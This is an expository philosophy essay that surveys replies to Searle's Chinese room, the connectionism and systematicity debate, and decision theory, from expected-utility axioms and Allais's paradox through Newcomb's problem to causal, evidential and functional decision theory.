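This answer assumes that if there were any understanding inside Searle's head, it would be his. Defenders of the *virtual mind reply* deny this. They say running the program might create a second mind, distinct from both Searle and the system, much as one games console can run several characters. Cole, who has defended this view in his own papers, asks us to suppose that the people outside send in questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle or draw on his memories. If they express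 anyone's understanding, it is someone else's, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nobody in the room understands it.

The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce a disembodied understanding without affecting that person's own consciousness. This does sound odd, but most of us would also find it odd that billions of cells can understand English when none of them does individually, if we didn't already know it. The virtual mind reply shows that premise 2 cannot refute the claim that running the program creates understanding, though it doesn't prove that the program understands Chinese.

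Supporters of the *robot reply* accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but they think it might understand if it had a body with cameras and arms, because people learn what hamburgers are by seeing and eating them. Searle answered that the camera would only send in more symbols. He could sit inside the robot and process them without knowing that they came from a camera, or that the symbols he sent out moved the robot's arms. Language models that accept images face the same objection, since an image reaches the model as numbers. Searle's answer leaves out the regular causal connection between these symbols and hamburgers, which the symbols in the original room lacked. Many philosophers think such connections help give words their meaning.

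The *brain simulator reply* supposes that the program copies the activity of a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle imagined operating water pipes with valves arranged like the speaker's synapses, and said that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He thought the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to cause thought. Zenon Pylyshyn objected with a case in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. You would go on talking exactly as before, but Searle would apparently have to say that at some point you stopped meaning anything by your words, even though nobody, perhaps not even you, could notice when.

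### Whether the architecture matters

Searle was attacking programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Connectionists use networks of units instead. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, Cameron Buckner and James Garson explain that each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. A negative weight means that one unit inhibits another. Usually the unit then adjusts the sum, for example by converting it to a value between 0 and 1.

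Suppose an output unit receives signals of 1 and 0.5 over connections with weights of 0.4 and −0.2. Ignoring any adjustment, its activation is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.7. A simple learning rule changes each weight by a tenth of the error multiplied by the incoming signal, so the weights rise by 0.07 and 0.035, to 0.47 and −0.165. Given the same signals again, the unit produces 0.3875, slightly closer to 1. Backpropagation extends this method to networks with "hidden" units between input and output by working out how much each earlier weight contributed to the error. Training repeats such steps hundreds of thousands of times or more.

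In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on the past tenses of 460 English verbs. During training it produced forms like "broked", a mistake children also make. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences built from a vocabulary of 23 words. It learned to make a verb agree with its subject even when other clauses separated them, as in "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats runs". Language models are also trained to predict the next word, but on vastly more text.

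Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the most influential objection to connectionism in 1988. They observed that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others of related structure. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". You would expect this if the mind has symbols for "John", "loves" and "Mary" and rules for combining them. But a connectionist network can learn to recognize one sentence without the other. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin concluded in 1990 that when a network is systematic, it is only by accident.

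They claimed that networks can explain systematic thought only by working as symbolic processors underneath. This is consistent with the fact that a network can run any symbolic program, since an engineer can build a computer's circuits out of network units.

The best reply is that symbolic architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can easily write rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". Both sides must also assume that the system has the right rules or weights, and a connectionist can say that learning produces those weights. Buckner and Garson report that nobody has found a standard of explanation that symbolic models meet and networks can't.

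Experiments have given mixed results. In 2018 João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake trained networks to interpret commands in a small artificial language. The networks correctly interpreted commands containing "jump around right", a phrase absent from their training data, but did very badly on commands longer or shorter than those used in training.

According to the entry's section on deep learning, early networks typically had one or two hidden layers, while deep ones have five to several hundred. Each layer builds on the patterns the previous one found, so a network for recognizing objects can go from edges to lines to shapes. AlphaZero, a deep network that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, defeated the best programs built on expert knowledge. But deep networks have peculiar weaknesses. Some can memorize randomly assigned labels for an entire data set, which doesn't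 help them classify new cases, and changes too small for people to see can make a network misclassify a photograph.

Buckner and Garson discuss no research newer than 2019, and they list breakthroughs in language processing as a question for the future. Those breakthroughs have since happened. They also say connectionist methods are far from explaining how people learn from a single example, but a language model can now use a made-up word correctly after being told its meaning once. Language models have no trouble with "Mary loves John" either. This is strong evidence that a network can learn to be systematic without anyone programming in the rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect such a network to have built something like a symbolic processor for itself. Performance alone can't show whether it has, so researchers would have to look at how the network represents "John" and "Mary" internally.

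### Which questions are independent

The Chinese room passes Turing's test by design, but if Searle is right, it understands nothing. A machine could also understand and still fail the test. Oppy and Dowe imagine a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which an interrogator could identify by asking "Are you a machine?"

Searle's question is also independent of the one about architecture. A language model is a neural network, but it runs on an ordinary computer, and with enough time and paper Searle could do all of its arithmetic by hand without understanding the words it produced. If his argument works against symbolic programs, it works against language models too. Showing that the mind needs symbols and rules, as Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to, would not answer his argument either, because in the room he was already following rules for manipulating symbols.

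The definition of AI determines whether Searle's argument matters. If the goal is a machine that thinks as humans do, his argument would show that no program can reach it. If the goal is a machine that acts rationally, engineers could carry on as before even if he were right. Searle seems to have missed this in 2014, when he dismissed Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence, arguing that malice requires consciousness and computers have none. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reply that someone who loses to a chess computer gains nothing by pointing out that it isn't conscious, and that the same would be true of people losing a war to machines.

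## Rational choice and Newcomb's problem

Russell's definition of a rational agent relies on expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and add the results. If a coin toss pays you $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and you value money in proportion to its amount, the toss is worth $50 to you. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why a rational person might maximize expected utility. Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory*, in the same encyclopedia, is mostly about which probabilities to use in the calculation.

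### The axioms behind expected utility

Steele and Stefánsson start from preferences, which they treat as judgments about which options are more desirable. To form an ordering, preferences must satisfy two axioms. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, you judge at least one to be at least as good as the other. *Transitivity* requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

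The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose you like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but you strictly prefer A to C. If you start with A, you should be willing to swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to get A back. You now have what you started with, minus a dollar, and someone could repeat the same trades with you. Completeness is harder to defend. It isn't obvious that you must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people reach the age of sixty. Most decision theorists therefore ask only that you could add the missing preferences without breaking the other axioms.

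An ordering doesn't show how much better one option is than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure this in 1944. Suppose you would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than Bangkok, and to Bangkok than Amsterdam. If a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is exactly as good to you as Bangkok, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. Measuring utility like this requires two more axioms:

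- *Continuity*: if B is between A and C in your ordering, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, it stays at least as good when you mix each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

Continuity implies that you would accept some tiny chance of death to gain $10. Many people say they wouldn't, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death.

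Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that your preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents you as always preferring the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so you can't use it to compare the strength of different people's preferences. You and a friend could have identical preferences over every lottery even if Cardiff thrilled you and was merely the least bad option for your friend.

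The theorem also doesn't prove that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, or that people who do satisfy them calculate expected utilities. Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem in 1954 that derives probabilities from preferences as well. Steele and Stefánsson concede in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* that those probabilities need not be the person's actual beliefs, though they think actual beliefs and desires still best explain why the preferences fit the formula. Weirich describes someone who, out of confusion, bets as if a coin had a 60 percent chance of landing heads, although past tosses have led him to believe the chance is 40 percent. His bets could satisfy every axiom and still be bad given what he believes. The theorem shows that his preferences are coherent, but most people want more than that from a theory of rational choice.

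### Allais's challenge to independence

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that violate independence, though many sensible people make them. In Steele and Stefánsson's version, you choose first between lotteries 1 and 2, then between lotteries 3 and 4, each decided by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
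| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose lottery 2 over lottery 1 because it guarantees $2,400, and lottery 3 over lottery 4 because they will probably get nothing either way. No utility function allows both preferences. If the utility of $0 is 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × *u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500), and the second implies that it is smaller. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in a pair pay the same, so the independence axiom implies that this column shouldn't affect the choice.

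John Broome and others reply that the table leaves out regret. If you win nothing in lottery 1, you have given up a certain $2,400, and you may regret it. In lottery 3, 66 of the 67 losing tickets would have lost in lottery 4 too, so you have much less to regret. If the two $0 outcomes are really different, the preferences no longer violate independence.

This is a good reply for people who would feel the regret, but the same reply could be used to excuse any violation of any axiom, which would leave the theory without content. It therefore needs a limit on which differences between outcomes can count. Lara Buchak instead gives up the axiom. In her theory, $0 is worth the same in every lottery, but people may give extra weight to the worst that could happen. For people who say that they simply dislike risk, her theory is a better description than the appeal to regret.

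### Savage and Jeffrey

Savage separates acts, states of the world and outcomes. An act *f* assigns an outcome to each state *s*, and its expected utility is

*U*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*ᵢ) × *u*(*f*(*s*ᵢ)).

Comparing acts state by state can mislead when the act affects the probabilities of the states. A student in Weirich's entry makes this mistake when he reasons that he shouldn't study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. Suppose passing is worth 100 units of utility and the effort of studying subtracts 10. Not studying is then better by 10 in either state. But if studying raises his chance of passing from 40 to 90 percent, its expected utility is 80, compared with 40 for not studying.

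Savage could get this right by choosing different states, such as "the student would pass either way" (40 percent), "he would pass only if he studied" (50 percent) and "he would fail either way" (10 percent). Steele and Stefánsson object that to choose these states, you must already know which states the student considers independent of his acts. That is information about the student's beliefs, which Savage was trying to derive from the student's preferences.

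Savage's theorem also requires preferences over every combination of states and outcomes, including absurd ones. If one outcome is drinking lemonade in hot weather, some act must produce that outcome when the weather is cold.

Richard Jeffrey's theory, from 1965, avoids both problems. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, and defines the desirability of a proposition *p* by the different ways *p*ᵢ in which it could be true:

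*Des*(*p*) = Σ *P*(*p*ᵢ | *p*) × *Des*(*p*ᵢ).

Here *P*(*p*ᵢ | *p*) is the probability of *p*ᵢ given *p*. The student can now use "pass" and "fail" as his states, because the formula already accounts for the effect of studying. But preferences no longer determine beliefs, since the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two events is more likely. Many economists dislike this because they think preferences are all that behaviour reveals. It matters less to anyone who thinks people have beliefs whether or not their choices reveal them. On that view, Jeffrey has the better theory of ordinary decisions. A problem with his formula is that it counts everything an act is evidence for, including things the act does nothing to cause.

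### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case where this matters, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

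| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* weighs outcomes by their probability given that you choose the option, as in Jeffrey's formula. With *S*ᵢ for the possible states,

*EU*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*S*ᵢ | *A*) × *U*(*A* & *S*ᵢ).

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way people choose, the results are:

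- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

*Causal decision theory* weighs outcomes by what the option would bring about:

*EU*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*A* > *S*ᵢ) × *U*(*A* & *S*ᵢ),

where "*A* > *S*ᵢ" means that if you did *A*, *S*ᵢ would be the case. Your choice can't change what is already in the box, so the probability that the million is there is the same number *p* for both options. One box is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Both boxes are worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which comes to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is.

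A predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss could create the conflict. If her accuracy is *a*, the evidential expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000*a*, and that of taking both is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*a*. The two are equal when *a* = 0.5005, so one-boxing has the higher expected value once her accuracy passes 50.05 percent.

Nozick wrote that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly on what it is. According to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 percent of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose both boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

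David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that Newcomb's problem is less exotic than it looks. He imagined two prisoners who can each take $1,000, and who each get $1 million if the other declines the $1,000. If the prisoners think alike, one prisoner's declining is good evidence that the other will decline too, but it has no effect on what the other does. Each prisoner's payoffs are the same as those in the table above.

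### How the causal theory developed

Nozick presented the problem as a clash between the principle of maximizing expected utility and the principle of dominance, the rule that you should choose an option if it is better in every state. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested ending the clash by replacing conditional probabilities with the probabilities of "if I did this, that would happen". Both principles then favour taking both boxes.

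Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion and published it in 1978. They distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in getting what you want, and argued that only usefulness should guide choice. Learning that you were about to take only one box would be excellent news, but taking only one would not make you any richer.

Stalnaker's formula has a technical problem with chance. If you don't toss a coin, it may be false that it would have landed heads if you had tossed it, and also false that it would have landed tails, so the probabilities in the formula don't add up to one. Brian Skyrms avoided this in 1980 by separating the factors you can't influence from the ones you can. He calculated the act's expected utility for each full description of the factors you can't influence, then averaged the results.

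Lewis's version of 1981 is similar. His states are "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a complete account of how the things you care about depend on what you do now:

*EU*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*K*ᵢ) × *U*(*K*ᵢ & *A*).

Lewis has to be strict about what counts as a state. If you describe Newcomb's problem using the states "she predicted correctly" and "she predicted wrongly", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the same formula gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. But whether her prediction is correct depends partly on what you choose, so these states aren't dependency hypotheses. The student who refused to study made the same kind of mistake by using "pass" and "fail" as states.

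Medical cases provide the strongest support for the causal theory. In an example from Skyrms, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Refusing to smoke would be good evidence that you don't have the lesion, but it wouldn't improve your health, so in this example it is rational to smoke if you enjoy it.

Ellery Eells argued that evidential theorists can say this too. If you already know how much you want to smoke, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. The same reasoning would lead them to take both of Newcomb's boxes, if knowing their own beliefs and desires told them everything relevant about the prediction. But if the predictor understands you better than you understand yourself, your choice is still evidence of the prediction, and Eells's argument fails in the kind of case that makes Newcomb's problem hard.

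### "Why aren't you rich?"

The most common objection to taking both boxes is that one-boxers do much better. With a predictor that is 99 percent accurate, 99 out of 100 one-boxers get the million, compared with one out of 100 two-boxers. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They argue that one-boxers do better because the predictor had usually put the million in their box, and that anyone, given the boxes they faced, would get $1,000 more by taking both.

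Weirich, who defends the causal theory, adds that it would be rational to turn yourself into a one-boxer before the predictor makes her prediction. If you haven't, you may have failed to prepare, but taking both boxes is still the rational choice once they are in front of you. This position is consistent and less odd than it sounds, even though it means that a rational person should sometimes want to be someone who will act irrationally. For example, a bully may leave you alone if he knows that you fly into a rage when provoked, even though the rage itself isn't rational.

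### Egan, Ahmed and unstable decisions

Other objections don't depend on one-boxing. Gibbard and Harper themselves described a man who knows that Death is a good predictor and will be waiting for him in either Damascus or Aleppo. Neither choice is stable, because if he decides to stay in Damascus, he has reason to think he would be safer in Aleppo, and if he decides to leave, he has reason to stay.

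Andy Egan used a similar case against the causal theory in 2007. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot, knowing that pulling the trigger is evidence that he has a brain lesion that ruins his aim. Suppose a hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −100 and not shooting is worth 0. He thinks his chance of having the lesion is 5 percent, rising to 80 percent if he shoots and falling to 1 percent if he doesn't. Shooting can't give him the lesion, so a simple causal calculation uses the 5 percent and gives shooting a value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. It therefore favours shooting, even though he should expect to miss if he shoots. Egan thinks this is plainly the wrong answer.

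Many causal theorists reply by appealing to *ratifiability*. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility when you suppose you will choose it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because someone about to take one box would still gain $1,000 by taking both. In the assassin's case, shooting isn't ratifiable, because it is worth −78 if we suppose he will shoot. Not shooting isn't ratifiable either, because if he isn't going to shoot, he probably doesn't have the lesion, and shooting would be worth 8.9.

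James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius say that his deliberation should settle on a probability of shooting. With these numbers, it settles at about 10 percent, where his chance of having the lesion is 1 in 11 and the two options are equally good. But Egan thinks a theory should rule out shooting, and their approach doesn't. J. Dimitri Gallow and David Barnett do better by measuring *how* ratifiable an option is. They subtract the value of the alternative from the value of the option, supposing in both cases that he takes the option. Shooting scores −78 and not shooting scores −8.9, so he should not shoot. Their rule also favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, by $1,000 to −$1,000. Critics include Jack Spencer, who argues that the rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent knows is best. Weirich counts instability as an open problem, but Egan's case seems to call for a better causal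 theory rather than an evidential one.

Arif Ahmed's 2013 counterexample to causal decision theory is about worlds where the past and the laws of nature determine everything people do. Causal theorists hold the past fixed when they ask what would happen if you acted differently. But in such a world, you could have acted differently only if the past or the laws had been different, so it is unclear what they should hold fixed when your payoff depends on the past or the laws. Adam Elga, Boris Kment and others have proposed changes to the theory, while Joyce, Melissa Fusco and Calum McNamara defend it as it is. Weirich lists these replies without explaining the counterexample, which is a pity because it doesn't need a predictor.

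### Functional decision theory

Neither entry explains functional decision theory, a third theory that has many supporters outside academic philosophy. Steele and Stefánsson don't mention it. Weirich gives it one sentence, citing *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) and saying that the theory "permits" one-boxing. It actually requires one-boxing in the standard problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that you ask which output of your decision procedure would have the best results. The predictor has an accurate model of how you decide, so your choice and her prediction are like two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Both will show 7336, though neither affects the other. If your procedure's output is "one box", she has very probably predicted it, and the expected utilities are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.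 The lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so a follower of the theory smokes. The theory belongs to a family called logical decision theory, whose principle is to decide "as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm" (*Newcomb's Problem*, Alignment Forum).

Followers of the theory also do well in a case from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue you only if you are going to pay her $1,000 in town. If you follow causal or evidential decision theory, you won't pay once you are in town, because paying would gain you nothing by then. The driver foresees this and leaves you to die. Yudkowsky and Soares would pay, so she would rescue them.

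Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, explains his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One is that the theory tells you to suppose that a procedure has an output it doesn't have, which is mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility, including both that the box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions, but think people handle them well enough in practice. Schwarz also denies that agents who follow the theory simply do better. Someone who is already being blackmailed for $1 over a ruinous secret does far better by paying, even if people who never pay are blackmailed less often.

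William MacAskill makes the same point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. According to functional decision theory, you should take the left box, because if your decision procedure's output were "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb.

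Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that, before the prediction, it is well worth being someone who takes the left box, since this saves $100 at a risk of one in a trillion trillion. They argue more generally that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act in advance, it is rational to act as though you had. Causal theorists already agree that you should bind yourself if you get the chance. But they deny that this gives you a reason to take the left box when you never bound yourself and can see the bomb. One-boxers' average results don't settle that disagreement, because the average includes all the people who never found a bomb in the box.
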